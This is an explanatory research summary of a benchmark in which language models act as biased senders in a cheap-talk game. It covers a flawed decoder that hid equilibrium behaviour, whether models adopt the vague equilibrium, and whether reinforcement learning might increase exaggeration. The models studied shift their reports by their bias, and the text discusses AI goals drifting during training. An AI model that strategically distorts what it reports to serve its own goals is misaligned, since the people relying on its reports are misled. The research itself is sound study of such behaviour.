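At zero bias every model reported the state exactly, and the information score of 0.996 presumably reflects the division into bins. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The score falls as the bias rises, as theory predicts, but far less than in equilibrium. At a bias of 0.01, it falls by about 4% for the models and by almost half in equilibrium.

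Adding the bias to every report isn't an equilibrium strategy, because once the receiver subtracts it, the sender would gain by adding more. The models don't add more. Cai and Wang found in 2006 that people in the laboratory, like the models, tend to reveal more than the best equilibrium allows.

### A measurement error that hid the equilibrium

The benchmark also included prompts that told the models how many cells the most informative equilibrium has. The original analysis of the answers was badly wrong because it took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from that number to the state. This method works when every message is a bare number, but some answers named a cell by its label, such as "Interval 7", and others gave the cell's boundaries. The program therefore treated the label 7 and a boundary of 0.51 as points on the same scale.

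GPT-5.5 was the clearest case in which the original analysis underestimated how much information a sender conveyed. At a bias of 0.01, it stated the exact boundaries of the seven-cell equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the original analysis found only two cells and an information score of 0.170. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then decoded each type of message separately, using the midpoint for a stated interval and the average state for a label. They found six cells in the same messages and a score of 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529.

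They also found that the original procedure for counting cells penalised extra cells so heavily that it could never report more than two. A decoder that relied only on a general numerical representation of the text could not read numbers, so it made nearly complete revelation look like babbling, which could be mistaken for a collapse in communication. The finding that models add the bias doesn't depend on these decoders, because it comes from comparing the stated number directly with the state.

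### Models that can state the equilibrium but don't use it

For the prompts that gave the number of cells, the researchers also checked each message without a fitted decoder, by looking for a stated interval and testing whether it was the equilibrium cell containing the state. As a control, they gave the models a number that was too large by two, so no equilibrium has that many cells.

| Model | Correct cell, given the right number | True equilibrium cell, given an impossible number |
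|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B | under 1% | 0% |

The ranges cover the four positive biases. Of the eight models, only the top four are reasoning models. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the impossible number and stated the true partition, which suggests it computed the partition. The other reasoning models almost never did, so they may produce a partition for whatever number they receive. Hasani Balyani and colleagues add that the formula is standard and probably appears in the training data.

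None of the models adopted the equilibrium unless the prompt described it. Confusion about the game can't explain most of the reasoning models' failure to adopt it, since they correctly gave both players' ideal actions in 41 of 45 test questions. Including the description raised the model's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

### Why vagueness did not pay

The hint made the models perform worse because the benchmark represents the receiver as a statistical procedure that fits the best estimate of the state to all of a model's messages at a given bias. If the model always adds b, the procedure subtracts it, so the model avoids the loss from coarse reports, just like a sender who could commit to reporting exactly.

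A real receiver has to form her expectations before she hears the message, so a sender can exploit them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness is advantageous. The models in the benchmark also answer each prompt separately and never learn from the outcome. They know their bias exactly, whereas an AI whose goals have drifted slightly in training may not know that it has one. No later study appears to have tested language models in this game with a smaller positive bias.

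Within these limits, the models' behaviour looks continuous at zero bias. Their reports approach the truth as the bias shrinks, and even a receiver who believed them would lose less than a receiver in the best equilibrium.

Reinforcement learning on payoffs might increase the exaggeration, as it does in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. But the gain from exaggerating further is only b², and no one has tested whether language models would learn from so small a reward.
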